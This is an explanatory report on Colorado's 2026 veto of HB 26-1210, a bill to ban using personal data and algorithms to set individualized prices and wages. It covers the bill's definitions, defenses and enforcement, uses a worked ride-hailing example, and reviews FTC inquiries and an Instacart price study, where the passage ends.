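# Colorado's 2026 veto of HB 26-1210, a bill limiting AI-set prices and wages

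## What did the governor veto, and what are individualized prices and wages?

On June 2, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed House Bill 26-1210, which would have barred companies from using personal data to set a particular shopper's price or a particular worker's pay. The legislature had finished work on the bill on May 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Polis called the bill too broad. In his veto letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he wrote that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices," and that many Coloradans would lose discounts as a result. EPIC, a privacy group that had testified for the bill, disputed this in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), replying that the text exempted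 a long list of discounts. The ban would have taken effect on August 12, 2026. Because of the veto, companies could still use personal data to set prices and pay, subject to any limits in other laws.

The bill allowed student discounts and fares that rise with demand, and neither side was asking for everyone to always pay the same price. The argument therefore depends on distinguishing between kinds of price differences that are easy to confuse.

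### One box of diapers, four price tags

Colorado Politics' *Gov. Polis rejects bill to ban data-driven pricing* reported that Senator Iman Jodeh, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for it by describing a company that raises the price of diapers because its data show that a parent urgently needs them. Suppose a store normally charges $20 for a box of diapers. The table shows four ways of pricing the box, with invented amounts.

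| Kind of price | The tag | Who gets that price |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | $20 | Everyone |
| Dynamic price | $22 on a busy Saturday, $19 on a slow Tuesday | Everyone who shops at that moment |
| Group discount | $20, or $17 with a student card | Anyone who meets the posted condition |
| Individualized price | $24 on one phone and $18 on another, in the same minute | The shopper whose data led to it |

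A uniform price is one price for all buyers of the same thing at the same time. Most people assume they are getting one. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, made that assumption the starting point of its August 2026 draft policy, *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). According to the agency, a shopper in a store reasonably expects the shelf price to be the price for any other customer there at that time, and expects the same of a product page on a retailer's website.

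With dynamic pricing, the price changes over time with supply and demand, and it can change quickly and differ over short distances. In the FTC's example, a ride service's fares vary between two adjoining neighborhoods because one has more waiting riders or fewer free cars. Two people on the same corner who request the same trip at the same moment would still see the same fare, so the price is not individualized. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) notes that some discussions treat prices built on personal data as a form of dynamic pricing. A company can also combine dynamic and individualized pricing by letting the base fare follow demand and then adjusting it for each rider.

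A group discount depends on who the buyer is, but the seller announces the rule, so the buyer knows about it and decides whether to claim the lower price.

An individualized price depends on data about the person, or about a group in which the seller has placed the person. For example, a store might sort its customers into five tiers by how urgently they seem to need something and quote each tier a different price. Each price would still be individualized, even if thousands of people shared it. The bill's definition of "individualized" also covered any "group, band, class, or tier" of people with particular traits or habits.

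How a shopper gets into a group is a better test than the group's size for telling a group discount from an individualized price. A student gets the discount by showing a card under a posted rule. The store's software puts the hurried parent in the high-urgency tier because it inferred urgency from her searches, and she may never learn that the tier exists. Cases in between caused much of the trouble in Colorado. If a store emails a coupon only to customers whose purchase history suggests they are about to leave for a competitor, the coupon is both a discount and individualized.

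Insurance and loans sit somewhat apart. The FTC points out that their prices necessarily turn on the customer, because the risk does. A driver with two recent accidents pays more for insurance because the insurer expects to pay out more on her behalf, which is a difference in cost. The hurried parent's diapers cost the store no more than anyone else's. (The bill dealt with insurers and lenders separately.)

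A shopper cannot tell from the tag alone whether a price was set for her or for everyone. A price of $24 could be what every customer is charged that Saturday. She would have to compare it with the price someone else sees for the same product at the same time. Even a difference would not prove that the price was individualized, because stores sometimes show different prices at random to test how customers respond.

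### Willingness to pay and the reservation wage

A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price at which that buyer would still buy. It depends on need and the available alternatives as well as wealth. A parent might pay $40 for diapers at midnight if there were no other way to get them, but refuse to pay one store more than $21 if the store across the road charges $21. This is why the FTC includes whether a customer is likely to comparison shop in its list of things a seller might want to learn from personal data.

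A seller can earn more by charging each shopper the most that shopper would pay. Suppose a box of diapers costs the store $12, and three shoppers would pay at most $30, $22 and $16. The best single price is $22, which sells two boxes for a total profit of $20. If the store knew all three limits, it could charge each shopper their limit and make a profit of $32.

In that example, the first shopper pays $8 more than under the single price, the second pays the same, and the third gets a box they could not afford at the single price. Critics of the practice focus on shoppers like the first, while defenders focus on shoppers like the third. It is hard to measure how these gains and losses balance out in real markets.

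A store has to guess a customer's limit from how people with similar data have behaved, and then weigh the profit from a sale against the chance of losing it. Suppose it estimates that the hurried parent has a 90% chance of buying at $20 and an 80% chance at $24. Multiplying each probability by the profit per box gives an expected profit of $7.20 at $20 and $9.60 at $24, so the store shows her $24. Another shopper, who usually checks other stores, might have a 50% chance of buying at $20 and a 90% chance at $18. For him, the same calculation gives an expected profit of $4.00 at $20 and $5.40 at $18, so the store shows him $18.

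Colorado's Senate Democrats, who supported the bill, gave an example in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, a site that collects legislators' announcements. Someone searches online for funeral homes and then goes to book a flight. The airline's software might conclude from the search history alone that this person is traveling to a funeral and would pay more. The example illustrates what an algorithm may do, and is not evidence that any airline does it.

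The FTC's draft describes the theoretical extreme, in which a monopolist with perfect knowledge of its customers charges each one the most they would pay. The monopolist then captures all the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The draft adds that real companies guess imperfectly and that competitors limit what they can charge in most markets. Both qualifications seem right, and they also apply to the diaper examples, since a store that overestimates a customer's limit loses the sale.

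The counterpart for workers is the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a worker would take the job or task. For example, a delivery platform might have three identical trips to fill and three drivers who would accept no less than $9, $12 and $15. If the platform must offer everyone the same rate, it has to pay $15 a trip, or $45 in total. If it can make each driver a separate offer, it can fill the same trips for $36. The $9 it saves comes out of the pay of the two drivers who would accept less than $15.

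Individualized wage setting means offering a worker pay that an algorithm has shaped using data about that worker, or about a group in which the company has placed the worker. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Inquiry into 'Personalized Pricing' and Gig-Worker Compensation Practices* (2026) lists location, phone usage, and prior acceptance of work offers among the inputs that AI tools can process to tailor pay. The offers a driver has accepted and turned down are a very good clue to the driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay the driver would accept. Unequal pay alone is not individualized wage setting. A warehouse's published higher rate for workers with five years' service is roughly the wage counterpart of a group discount, and a platform that raises every driver's rate on New Year's Eve is using the wage counterpart of dynamic pricing.

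Officials from both parties describe the mechanism similarly. State senator Mike Weissman, another of the bill's sponsors, said in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bill to Lower Costs, Boost Wages Passes Committee* that large corporations set prices as high as they think a person will pay and wages as low as they think a person will accept. He presented this as established fact. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC under President Trump, was opening an inquiry into whether and how companies do this when he said in October 2026 that consumers deserve to know whether companies use personal data to estimate the highest price they can charge each of them, and that workers deserve to know whether such data affect their pay.

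### Where AI comes in

Many descriptions of the bill emphasize AI. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) summarized it as a limit on the use of "artificial intelligence and other data" to set prices and wages, and Weissman also spoke of corporations using artificial intelligence. "AI-set prices" is convenient but imprecise shorthand for these practices.

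The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* covered technology that used "statistical modeling, data analytics, artificial intelligence, or other data processing techniques" to analyze data about people, if the result had more than an incidental influence on the price or wage. A neural network trained on millions of browsing histories would have met that description. So, it seems, would a spreadsheet formula that added 5% for customers who had never returned an item. The bill would not have covered an advanced AI system that forecast weekend demand from the weather and the stock on the shelves, and then changed the price for everyone, because that system would have used no data about individual shoppers.

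AI still matters because it helps companies individualize prices on a large scale. A car dealer who glances at a customer's watch before naming a price is estimating willingness to pay, but the bill covered only technology and would not have applied to him. He can do this for a few customers a day, using whatever he happens to notice, while a company with good software can do it for every visitor to a website, using many faint signals that would each mean little to a salesman. Ordinary statistics can do some of this, but machine learning handles very large numbers of inputs better, which is presumably why sponsors and reporters used the term "AI".

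### Two names for one practice

Critics call individualized pricing "surveillance pricing," while businesses mostly prefer "personalized pricing." "Surveillance" emphasizes that companies get the data by watching people, and it makes even a birthday coupon sound faintly sinister. "Personalized" suggests a service for the customer's benefit and gives no hint that the customer might pay more. The National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association, used the phrase "personalized savings" when it welcomed the veto in *Polis veto protects low prices, discounts and rewards for Colorado consumers* (2026). It also used "algorithmic pricing," a broader term that includes repricing a whole store without any data about individual shoppers.

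The dispute over what to call the practice predates the Colorado bill. In July 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, a Biden appointee, ordered a group of data and pricing firms to hand over information about what it publicly called "surveillance pricing." Commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted for the orders but objected to the name. In her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she wrote that the term's negative connotations might suggest that the practice is always nefarious, and asked for neutral wording that did not prejudge difficult issues. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), Ferguson also disliked the term, and businesses and pricing experts had criticized it.

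By August 2026 the FTC had switched to the term "personalized pricing," which it defined in its notice about the draft policy as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual consumer is willing to spend (FTC, 2026). That is narrower than the definition given above, because a store can use personal data without estimating what anyone is willing to spend. For example, it might send the same coupon to everyone whose data show a new baby in the house.

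Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'* reported that CBS News and PBS, which had both used "surveillance pricing" before, adopted "personalized pricing" within days. It argued that the new term's spread would be a sign that business interests were winning. The choice of term does not split neatly along party lines. Gizmodo reported that both Republicans and Democrats attacked "surveillance pricing" under that name at a Senate hearing earlier that month.

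Both names have some basis. Companies do collect much of the data by observing people, and some of the resulting prices are lower than they would otherwise be. But a reader who accepts either name accepts part of a conclusion before seeing the evidence. "Individualized pricing" leaves open how the company got the data and whether the price went up or down. Consumer Reports, which wants lawmakers to ban the practice, has also used the phrase "individualized prices," and the Colorado bill's operative clauses prohibited "individualized price setting" and "individualized wage setting," though its title included "surveillance." From here on, this report therefore uses "individualized" for both prices and wages, and keeps "surveillance pricing" for critics' own statements and the titles of laws.

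## What exactly would the bill have prohibited?

HB 26-1210 would have banned individualized price setting and individualized wage setting by any "person," in one short sentence each. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1426* (2026), which restates the definitions in the state's consumer protection law, includes corporations and other commercial entities in the definition of "person." HB 26-1210 had no exemption for small businesses, so a corner shop and an airline would have faced the same rule.

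The rule's scope depended on several linked definitions. The final wording dates from early May 2026, when the Senate passed an amended version and the House accepted it. The Colorado General Assembly sent that text to Polis with only numbering changes and a few small corrections.

### From personal data to a prohibited price

The bill's prohibition built on the term "surveillance data," which the Colorado General Assembly defined as data that someone obtains through "observation, inference, or surveillance" of a consumer or worker and that relates to personal characteristics, online behaviors or biometrics. Data that a company bought, such as from a broker, also counted.

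"Personal characteristics" was the broadest of those categories. It started from the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data protection law. Under that act's definitions, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, personal data means information that can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person, excluding government records and facts that people have made public themselves. The bill covered both. A store that quoted higher prices to people whose homes had sold for more than $1 million, according to county records, would have been using surveillance data, even though anyone can look up a sale price. The category also included genetic information and what the Privacy Act calls sensitive data, such as health conditions, religious beliefs and a phone's location to within 1,850 feet. A catch-all added a person's "qualities, features, attributes, or traits," whether or not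 they can change.

The bill defined "online behaviors" more broadly than the name suggests. They included a person's actions, habits, preferences and financial circumstances, if a company could observe or infer them by digital or electronic means. The purchase history a supermarket collects by scanning a loyalty card at the checkout would apparently have counted, even for a customer who never shopped online. "Biometrics" included fingerprints, voiceprints and maps of a face. The bill extended this definition to workers, because the Privacy Act protects people only as consumers.

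The bill was less clear about facts that people volunteer. When a student shows a cashier a student card, it seems a stretch to call that observation or surveillance. But the definition also covered information that a company had "otherwise acquired," and the drafters wrote a specific defense for student discounts, which suggests they thought the definition might apply to those discounts.

The bill defined a "price or wage setting algorithm" (PWSA) as software that analyzed surveillance data, with or without AI, and was a "substantial factor" in a price or wage offered to an individual. A factor could be small and still count as substantial, as long as it was more than de minimis (too small to matter) or incidental. The bill set no percentage, so if software moved the price of a $20 box of diapers by 40 cents, a company could have argued that the effect was incidental, and a customer could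 have argued that 2% on every box was not.

As worded, the bill required the software to be a substantial factor in the price or wage, but not the personal data it analyzed. Suppose a pricing system sets the whole price of a hotel room from forty inputs, one of which is the guest's browsing history, and that history hardly ever changes the result. Read literally, the system would meet both conditions, because it analyzes surveillance data and is a substantial factor in the price. A week before the veto, Michael Kilgarriff, a lawyer at the firm Buchalter, gave clients a narrower reading in *Colorado HB26-1210* (2026). He wrote that the question was whether a tool relied on surveillance data in a way that materially influenced the particular price or wage. The sponsors probably meant this, although it doesn't quite match the bill's wording.

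"Individualized price setting" meant using a PWSA, or its output, to determine a price offered to a consumer, even if the consumer did not buy. Because using the output counted, a store would still have been covered if an outside vendor ran the software or a manager approved each price. "Price" included fees and any other material terms that directly affected what the customer paid.

Under the bill, surveillance data could describe a group as well as a single customer, so the price ban could be read to cover some uniform prices. Suppose a supermarket used software to analyze all its loyalty card records and then set one shelf price for cereal. It would be analyzing data about people and offering the resulting price to individuals. The bill defined "individualized" but did not make that definition a separate condition of the price ban. One more sentence could have clarified whether the ban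 covered such prices. Without it, a court would probably still have ruled that a uniform price was not individualized, because otherwise the word would have had no effect.

The bill borrowed its definition of "consumer" from Colorado's law on automatically renewing contracts. That definition used to cover only individuals buying for personal, family or household purposes. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-145* (2025) widened it to any person seeking or acquiring goods, services, money or credit, effective February 16, 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Updates Requirements for Consumer- and Business-Facing Automatically Renewing Contracts* (2026) confirms that it now includes businesses. A restaurant buying flour would therefore have been a consumer under the bill. This might not have helped the restaurant much, because a PWSA had to affect a price offered to "an individual."

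### Location, lenders and insurers

The bill excluded some activities from its definition of individualized price setting. A seller could have used a customer's location or internet address to identify the customer's jurisdiction, but only to show what was available there, display the right currency, calculate tax or comply with local regulations. For example, a website could have looked up a customer's city to add the correct sales tax, but not to charge more in a wealthy suburb.

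The definition also excluded credit decisions by mortgage brokers and by listed types of licensed or chartered lenders, such as banks, credit unions and mortgage companies. The exclusion covered account terms as well as approvals, so a bank could still have charged a riskier borrower more interest. The lender had to be the "true lender," so a bank named on the paperwork did not qualify if another company held the predominant economic interest in the loan. This would have kept an online loan company from using a bank's exemption by routing its loans through the bank.

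The definition excluded insurers' actions to the extent that a section of Colorado insurance law and the insurance commissioner's rules under it already governed them.

### Eight defenses a company could prove

Many more practices met the definition but had a defense. Under the bill, a person "has not engaged in individualized price setting" if the person "can demonstrate" one of eight things. The examples in the table are invented.

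| What the company would have had to show | Example |
|---|---|
| The price differed because the cost of serving the customer differed | A furniture store charges more to deliver to a house 40 miles away |
| The price differed because of timing, including changes in supply and demand | A hotel charges more on the weekend of a big concert |
| The discount was open on equal terms to everyone who met published criteria, or to all members of a broad, publicly recognized group | A shop takes 10% off for anyone who joins its mailing list, or for teachers |
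| The discount was open on equal terms to every member of a loyalty, membership or rewards program, under published conditions | Every cardholder pays $3 for a $4 coffee |
| The company gave a good-faith refund, credit or discount, below a price it had already offered, in response to a complaint, service failure, billing dispute, cancellation request or similar contact | An internet provider takes $20 off the bill after an outage |
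| The price came from a published need-based program: hospital discounted care, sliding scale fees, or charity care and medical financial assistance | A clinic charges patients according to income |
| The customer had a subscription or other continuing agreement with a recurring price that no PWSA had influenced | A gym charges every member $40 a month |
| The company refused credit, or refused a transaction, because of a consumer credit report or information that the application required | A store's payment plan turns down an applicant who recently defaulted |

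The words "can demonstrate" put the burden of proof on the company. Colorado's model jury instructions, in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *The Colorado Consumer Protection Act*, require a plaintiff to prove each element of a claim, and a defendant to prove any affirmative defense, by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A customer suing under the bill would have had to show that the company used a PWSA to set the price. The company would then have had to show, for example, that the extra $15 reflected the cost of a longer delivery. If the evidence on delivery costs had been evenly balanced, the company would have lost. A bank relying on the credit exclusion would probably have been in a stronger position, because the customer would first have had to show that the bank's conduct met the definition.

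In practice, this would have favored businesses with good records. A hotel with a simple pricing rule for concert weekends could have printed out the rule, but one whose software combined demand forecasts with each guest's booking history would have had to separate the two well enough to show that demand explained the price difference.

Several of the defenses had strict limits. The defenses for public discounts and loyalty programs both required "equal terms" and published conditions, and the argument over tailored coupons is largely about those requirements. The customer service defense applied only to price reductions, and only when something had prompted them. The credit report defense allowed a store that was not an exempt lender to turn down a risky applicant, but it did not cover charging that applicant more.

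The subscription defense is the oddest because it seems unnecessary for the subscription fee itself. A price that no PWSA influenced would not have been individualized price setting anyway. But under a literal reading, a retailer that charged every member the same annual fee could have argued that the defense also covered individualized prices for the products it sold to those members. The drafting left this argument open, though a court would probably have rejected it because it would have let a company avoid the ban by running a membership program.

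### The rule for wages

The ban on individualized wage setting likewise barred anyone from using a PWSA or its output to determine a wage offered to a worker. The bill defined "wage" broadly as the material terms offered in exchange for labor, including hourly rates, piece rates, salaries, bonuses, commissions and "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings." A delivery app that paid every driver the same rate per mile, but used personal data to decide who got the long, well-paid trips, would therefore have been setting wages. Kilgarriff told companies that the wage provisions deserved particular attention for this reason.

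The bill's definition of "worker" covered employees and anyone else doing work on behalf of, or for the benefit of, an employer or another person. Gig drivers would have qualified whether the law treated them as employees or independent contractors. The definition excluded workers engaged by the federal government, the state or other public entities, so a city could have used software that the bill would have barred private companies from using.

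The bill excluded two activities from individualized wage setting. A company could use an algorithm in deciding not to hire someone who had never worked for it or its affiliates. It could also carry out pay equity studies, compensation reviews and other work necessary to comply with discrimination and equal pay laws.

Beyond that, the company had one defense, and it had to prove both parts. First, it had to base individualized wages "solely" on data specific to that worker and directly related either to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired to do. Data about performance, or about new business the worker brought in, counted as related to the tasks. Second, the company had to disclose in plain language, before hiring and to everyone whose pay a PWSA helped to set, what data it used and how. Where equal pay or wage laws already required the same disclosures, complying with those laws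 was enough.

"Solely" was a strict condition. Suppose a warehouse calculated bonuses from each worker's years of service and items packed per hour. With proper disclosure, that formula would have been allowed. If the warehouse added a purchased score estimating how badly the worker needed money, the whole formula would have lost its defense, even if the score changed the bonus by only a few dollars. Estimates from other people's records would also have failed, because the data had to be specific to the individual worker.

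The bill included defenses for prices based on cost, timing, or supply and demand, but no equivalent defenses for wages. An employer would have needed one only if its pay software analyzed surveillance data. A restaurant that paid every cook double on New Year's Eve under a staff handbook policy, for example, would not have needed a defense.

The bill also required anyone using a PWSA to develop and publish "reasonable procedures" for keeping its data accurate, for telling workers on request what data it used to set their wages and how, and for letting workers correct or challenge that data. For shoppers, it required only the accuracy procedures. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1210* (2026), the version the House passed in March would have let consumers see and correct their data too. Under the final bill, a worker who suspected unfair treatment could have started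 by asking the company what data it used and how, while a shopper would usually have needed a lawsuit or an official investigation to find out.

The publication duty may have applied more widely than the ban. It covered anyone who used a PWSA, and the exceptions for lenders and insurers appeared only in the definition of individualized price setting. On a literal reading, a bank whose loan software met the definition of a PWSA could have used it but would still have had to publish its procedures.

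### A ride-hailing trip, step by step

Representative Javier Mabrey, one of the bill's main sponsors, named "Uber wages" among its targets in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how the price rule and the wage rule would both have applied to a single trip.

On a Friday night, a woman in Denver requests a ride home through a ride-hailing app. The app calculates $18 from the distance and expected driving time. It adds $6, as it does for every rider in the area, because many people nearby want cars. Finally, a model adds $3 based on her history of nearly always accepting the first fare she sees, bringing her fare to $27.

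Even the first $18 may involve surveillance data. The app reads her pickup point from her phone, and a phone's precise location is sensitive data under the Privacy Act. The software analyzes that location to set the price, so it looks like a PWSA. The company has a defense, though, because the bill listed ride distance and ride time among the cost differences that justified a different price.

The company can also defend the next $6. It probably measures demand by counting the phones of people waiting nearby, which again uses location data, but the bill allowed price changes based on supply and demand.

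The last $3 is different because it comes from her record of accepting fares. The company observed that habit electronically, which makes it an online behavior and therefore surveillance data. The model analyzes it and changes her fare by $3 out of $27, or about 11%, which is hard to call incidental. The company has therefore used the output of a PWSA to determine a price offered to a consumer. None of the defenses fits, because she costs no more to drive than the man beside her, the extra charge is unrelated to the time of night, and it is not a discount. The bill would have prohibited the extra $3, and the company would have had to charge her $24. If the model had instead taken $3 off because she often compared apps, the same definitions would have applied, and the company would have needed a defense for the lower fare too.

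The company now has to offer the trip to a driver. It calculates $14 from distance and time and adds a $2 bonus that all nearby drivers get, for a total of $16. A second model predicts that this driver will take $13, based on his record of accepting low offers on most Friday nights, so the company offers him $13 instead.

The driver is a worker under the bill even if his contract calls him an independent contractor, and his payment for the trip is a wage. His record of accepting and declining offers is surveillance data for the same reason as the rider's. The model that cut his pay from $16 to $13 is a PWSA, so the company has engaged in individualized wage setting unless it can prove the wage defense.

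The bill allowed pay based on data "associated with a worker's performance," so a company that used a driver's past acceptances to set his offers might have argued that accepting trips is part of his performance. The driver could have answered that his willingness to work for less doesn't show how well he drives. He seems to have the better case, because the defense required data directly related to the tasks, and the company's model would be using his record to estimate the lowest pay he would accept. But the bill did not define performance, so a court or the attorney general would have had to settle the question. The company would also have lost the defense if it had not told the driver in plain language that his past acceptances affected his offers.

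The app gives the $2 bonus to drivers whose phones show they are nearby when riders' phones show high demand, so the software is analyzing location data about both. The company could defend a demand-based fare, but the wage rule had no such defense, and data about waiting riders is not specific to the individual driver. The company's best argument would have been that a bonus identical for every driver in the area is not individualized. That reading is sensible, but the driver's lawyer could point out that the bill's definition of "individualized" included groups.

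### Who could sue, and for how much

A violation would have been a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a 1969 law that officials and private citizens can enforce. The bill set no penalties of its own and relied on those in the act.

The attorney general and the district attorneys can ask a court to order a company to stop, and can seek civil penalties. Under the current statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation. The maximum rises to $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older. A company that disobeys a court order under the act faces up to $10,000 more for each violation. Polis signed separate changes to the act the day he vetoed the bill, but the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report* (2026) mentions no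 change to these amounts.

Counting each transaction separately makes the maximum penalty very high. If the ride-hailing company had added $3 to 100,000 fares, it would have collected $300,000 and faced up to $2 billion in penalties. A court would be unlikely to order anything close to that, but the figure helps explain why a company might worry about a vague definition.

Actual or potential customers injured by a deceptive practice can sue, as can people injured in the course of their business or occupation. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113* allows a successful plaintiff to recover the largest of the actual damages, $500, or three times the actual damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. The company also pays the plaintiff's legal costs and reasonable attorney fees. If the rider who overpaid by $3 had sued individually and won, the award would have been the $500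 minimum. That minimum does not apply in class actions, where successful plaintiffs can get actual damages, court orders and legal fees. A successful class suit over all 100,000 fares would have brought $300,000 in damages, or $3 a ride.

Private plaintiffs also face obstacles that officials do not. Under the Colorado Judicial Branch's instructions, they must prove that the practice caused them actual losses and significantly affected the public. FindLaw's copy of the statute, *Attorney general and district attorneys concurrently responsible for enforcement*, shows that the state's lawyers need not prove a significant public impact. Senator Mike Weissman and Mabrey tried to change the public impact standard in 2025, but the Senate rejected their bill that April, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-157* (2025).

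That requirement could have been especially hard for workers to meet. Under the instructions, the test is whether the practice affected the public "as actual or potential consumers" of the defendant's goods or services. A rider could point to thousands of other riders, but a driver whose pay the company had cut would have had to explain how the cut affected the public as customers. Showing that thousands of other drivers were also underpaid might not have been enough. The bill did not adjust the test for wage cases. Courts might have done so, but until then underpaid workers would probably have depended heavily on the attorney general.

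A company could also have kept many disputes out of court by requiring customers to settle claims by private arbitration. The Consumer Protection Act does not prevent this, and the bill would not have either. In cases about false statements, Colorado's Supreme Court has held that a company is liable under the act only if it acted knowingly, and in 2019 the legislature added recklessness for certain violations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. The bill did not mention intent, so it is uncertain what a plaintiff would have had to prove about a company that did not realize its vendor's software used personal data.

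The bill allowed the attorney general to adopt rules for implementing and enforcing it, which could have cleared up some of these questions, but it did not require rules or set a deadline for them. Kilgarriff expected that an investigation would have examined how a system worked, what data it used, what the company had told consumers and workers, how the company managed its vendors, and whether it followed its own written procedures.

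The bill would have applied to conduct from August 12, 2026, ten weeks after Polis vetoed it, unless opponents had gathered enough signatures to force a statewide vote in November. Companies would have had those ten weeks to identify which of their systems were PWSAs and write the required disclosures, quite possibly without any rules to guide them.

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, estimated on April 9 that the bill would cost the state $0 in each of the first two budget years and require no new employees. They expected a minimal increase in work for the courts and the attorney general's office, partly because they assumed that people would follow the law. They did not estimate revenue from penalties because they could not know how many cases officials would bring. The estimate was based on the House's version of the bill, before the Senate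 amended it, and did not include what businesses would spend on compliance or what shoppers might gain or lose.

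## How do companies use personal data to set prices and pay, and how common is it?

Shoppers and drivers cannot see how a company arrived at the price or pay it offers them. Outsiders have had to rely on files from firms that sell pricing software, screenshots taken by volunteers, and records that drivers requested from Uber. From these sources, they know fairly well how the technology works, but much less about how many companies use it to change what a particular person pays or earns.

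### From a click to a price

A staff study by the FTC (2025) gives the fullest public description of the process. A retailer starts with data it already has, such as a customer's past purchases, her birthday and the email address she entered at checkout. Code on its website can record how far she scrolls, whether she highlights a product's name, and how much of a video she watches. The retailer can also import records from loyalty programs, booking systems and data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information).

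Software merges these records into a profile tied to an identifier, such as her email address or a browser cookie (a small file that lets a website recognize a returning visitor). If the retailer can recognize her in the store and in its app, what she taps on an in-store touchscreen can affect the promotions on her phone weeks later.

Next, the software infers things a shopper never told the retailer and puts her in a segment with similar people. FTC staff gave the example of a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula. A retailer could infer that she is a rushed parent who cares less about price. If she sorted a page of products from cheapest to most expensive, it might infer that she is on a tight budget.

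The retailer then has to predict how she would respond to a given price. The earlier diaper example assumed an 80% chance that a hurried parent would buy at $24. A real store has to estimate that number, and a good way to do so is to experiment. Suppose the store shows every visitor either $20 or $24 at random for a week, then sorts the results by segment. Among hurried parents, 900 of the 1,000 who saw $20 bought, compared with 800 of the 1,000 who saw $24, so the higher price earned more. Among bargain hunters, 500 out of 1,000 bought at $20 and only 100 out of 1,000 at $24, so the lower price earned more. The store can then quote $24 to hurried parents and $20 to bargain hunters.

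During the test week, shoppers were chosen at random to see the higher price. The price was individualized only afterward, when shoppers were chosen based on data about them.

A store could charge customers different prices without changing the price tag, for example by listing an item at $24 for everyone and sending bargain hunters a $4 coupon. FTC staff described a pharmacy that sends discount codes to occasional customers who might stop shopping there, but not to regular customers, who would probably buy anyway. A retailer can also reorder its search results, for example by showing a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first. That influences how much the parent spends, but the prices aren't individualized if each thermometer costs the same for everyone.

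Whatever the shopper does next goes back into her profile. If she buys at $24, the store has a little more reason to think that she and people like her will pay that much in the future.

### The same loop for pay

A gig platform can use the same process on its workers, and it gets a clearer signal than a store does. A shopper who leaves a website might have disliked the price or left for an unrelated reason, but a driver has to accept each offer, decline it or let it expire.

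Veena Dubal, a law professor, introduced the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for this kind of pay-setting in a 2023 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. According to CBS News, she found that companies using independent contractors collected data on where they live, when and where they work, how much they aim to earn, and which jobs they tend to accept. A platform could use such data to estimate each driver's chance of accepting $12, $13 or $14 for a trip, then offer the amount it expects to be most profitable. If the driver declines, the platform can raise the offer or try someone else, and it updates its estimate either way.

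Algorithmic pay-setting is harder for ordinary employees to spot. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, pay-setting algorithms are usually settings within scheduling, timekeeping and payroll software, such as a bonus threshold or an automatic deduction, rather than separate tools. An employee might see a smaller paycheck without knowing that a rule had changed.

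### What the FTC found in vendors' files

In July 2024, the FTC sent orders to eight firms. The following January, its staff published a study that used documents from six of them: Mastercard, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. The FTC was looking at middlemen that supply pricing tools and advice to other businesses, rather than at shops.

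The six firms had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing stores, hardware stores, car rental companies and online casinos. Several told the FTC that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed to raise profit margins by 1–4%. These figures are the firms' claims about their own products, and they combine the effects of higher prices, more sales and lower costs.

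The 250 clients cannot all be counted as companies that individualize prices. Some of the tools used total past sales of a product, such as eggs, to set one price for a whole group of stores. Others served wholesalers and manufacturers that sell only to businesses. Some of the firms objected that their tools did not set individualized prices and were not meant to. The FTC's staff did not publish a breakdown of these uses, partly because the law required them to protect the firms' trade secrets.

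The study's most memorable examples, including the pharmacy and the rushed parent, were hypothetical, as the staff said. They also said that their work on how the tools affect prices was unfinished. The study is good evidence that companies can buy software that individualizes prices and promotions, but it cannot show how often a shopper is shown such a price or whether that price is higher than it would otherwise have been.

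The FTC says its commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish the inquiry's early results. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republicans in the minority, had supported starting the inquiry but opposed releasing the results three days before President Trump took office. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" and accused the Democratic majority of rushing to meet a political deadline.

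Ferguson's description of the examples is accurate, but he did not argue that individualized pricing is rare. He wrote that the public would value a finished study. The study was never finished, and according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the Trump administration shelved the inquiry. When Ferguson opened a new inquiry as chairman in October 2026, he was still asking whether and how companies use personal data in this way.

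### What shoppers saw on Instacart

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union to test the prices shoppers saw on Instacart. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, had bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022.

The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, each at one store (three Safeways and two Targets). In four tests, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store in Instacart's app or website, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. In the fifth, volunteers did the same together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. In total, 437 people sent in prices, but many had missed an item or picked the wrong size, so the researchers analyzed results from 193.

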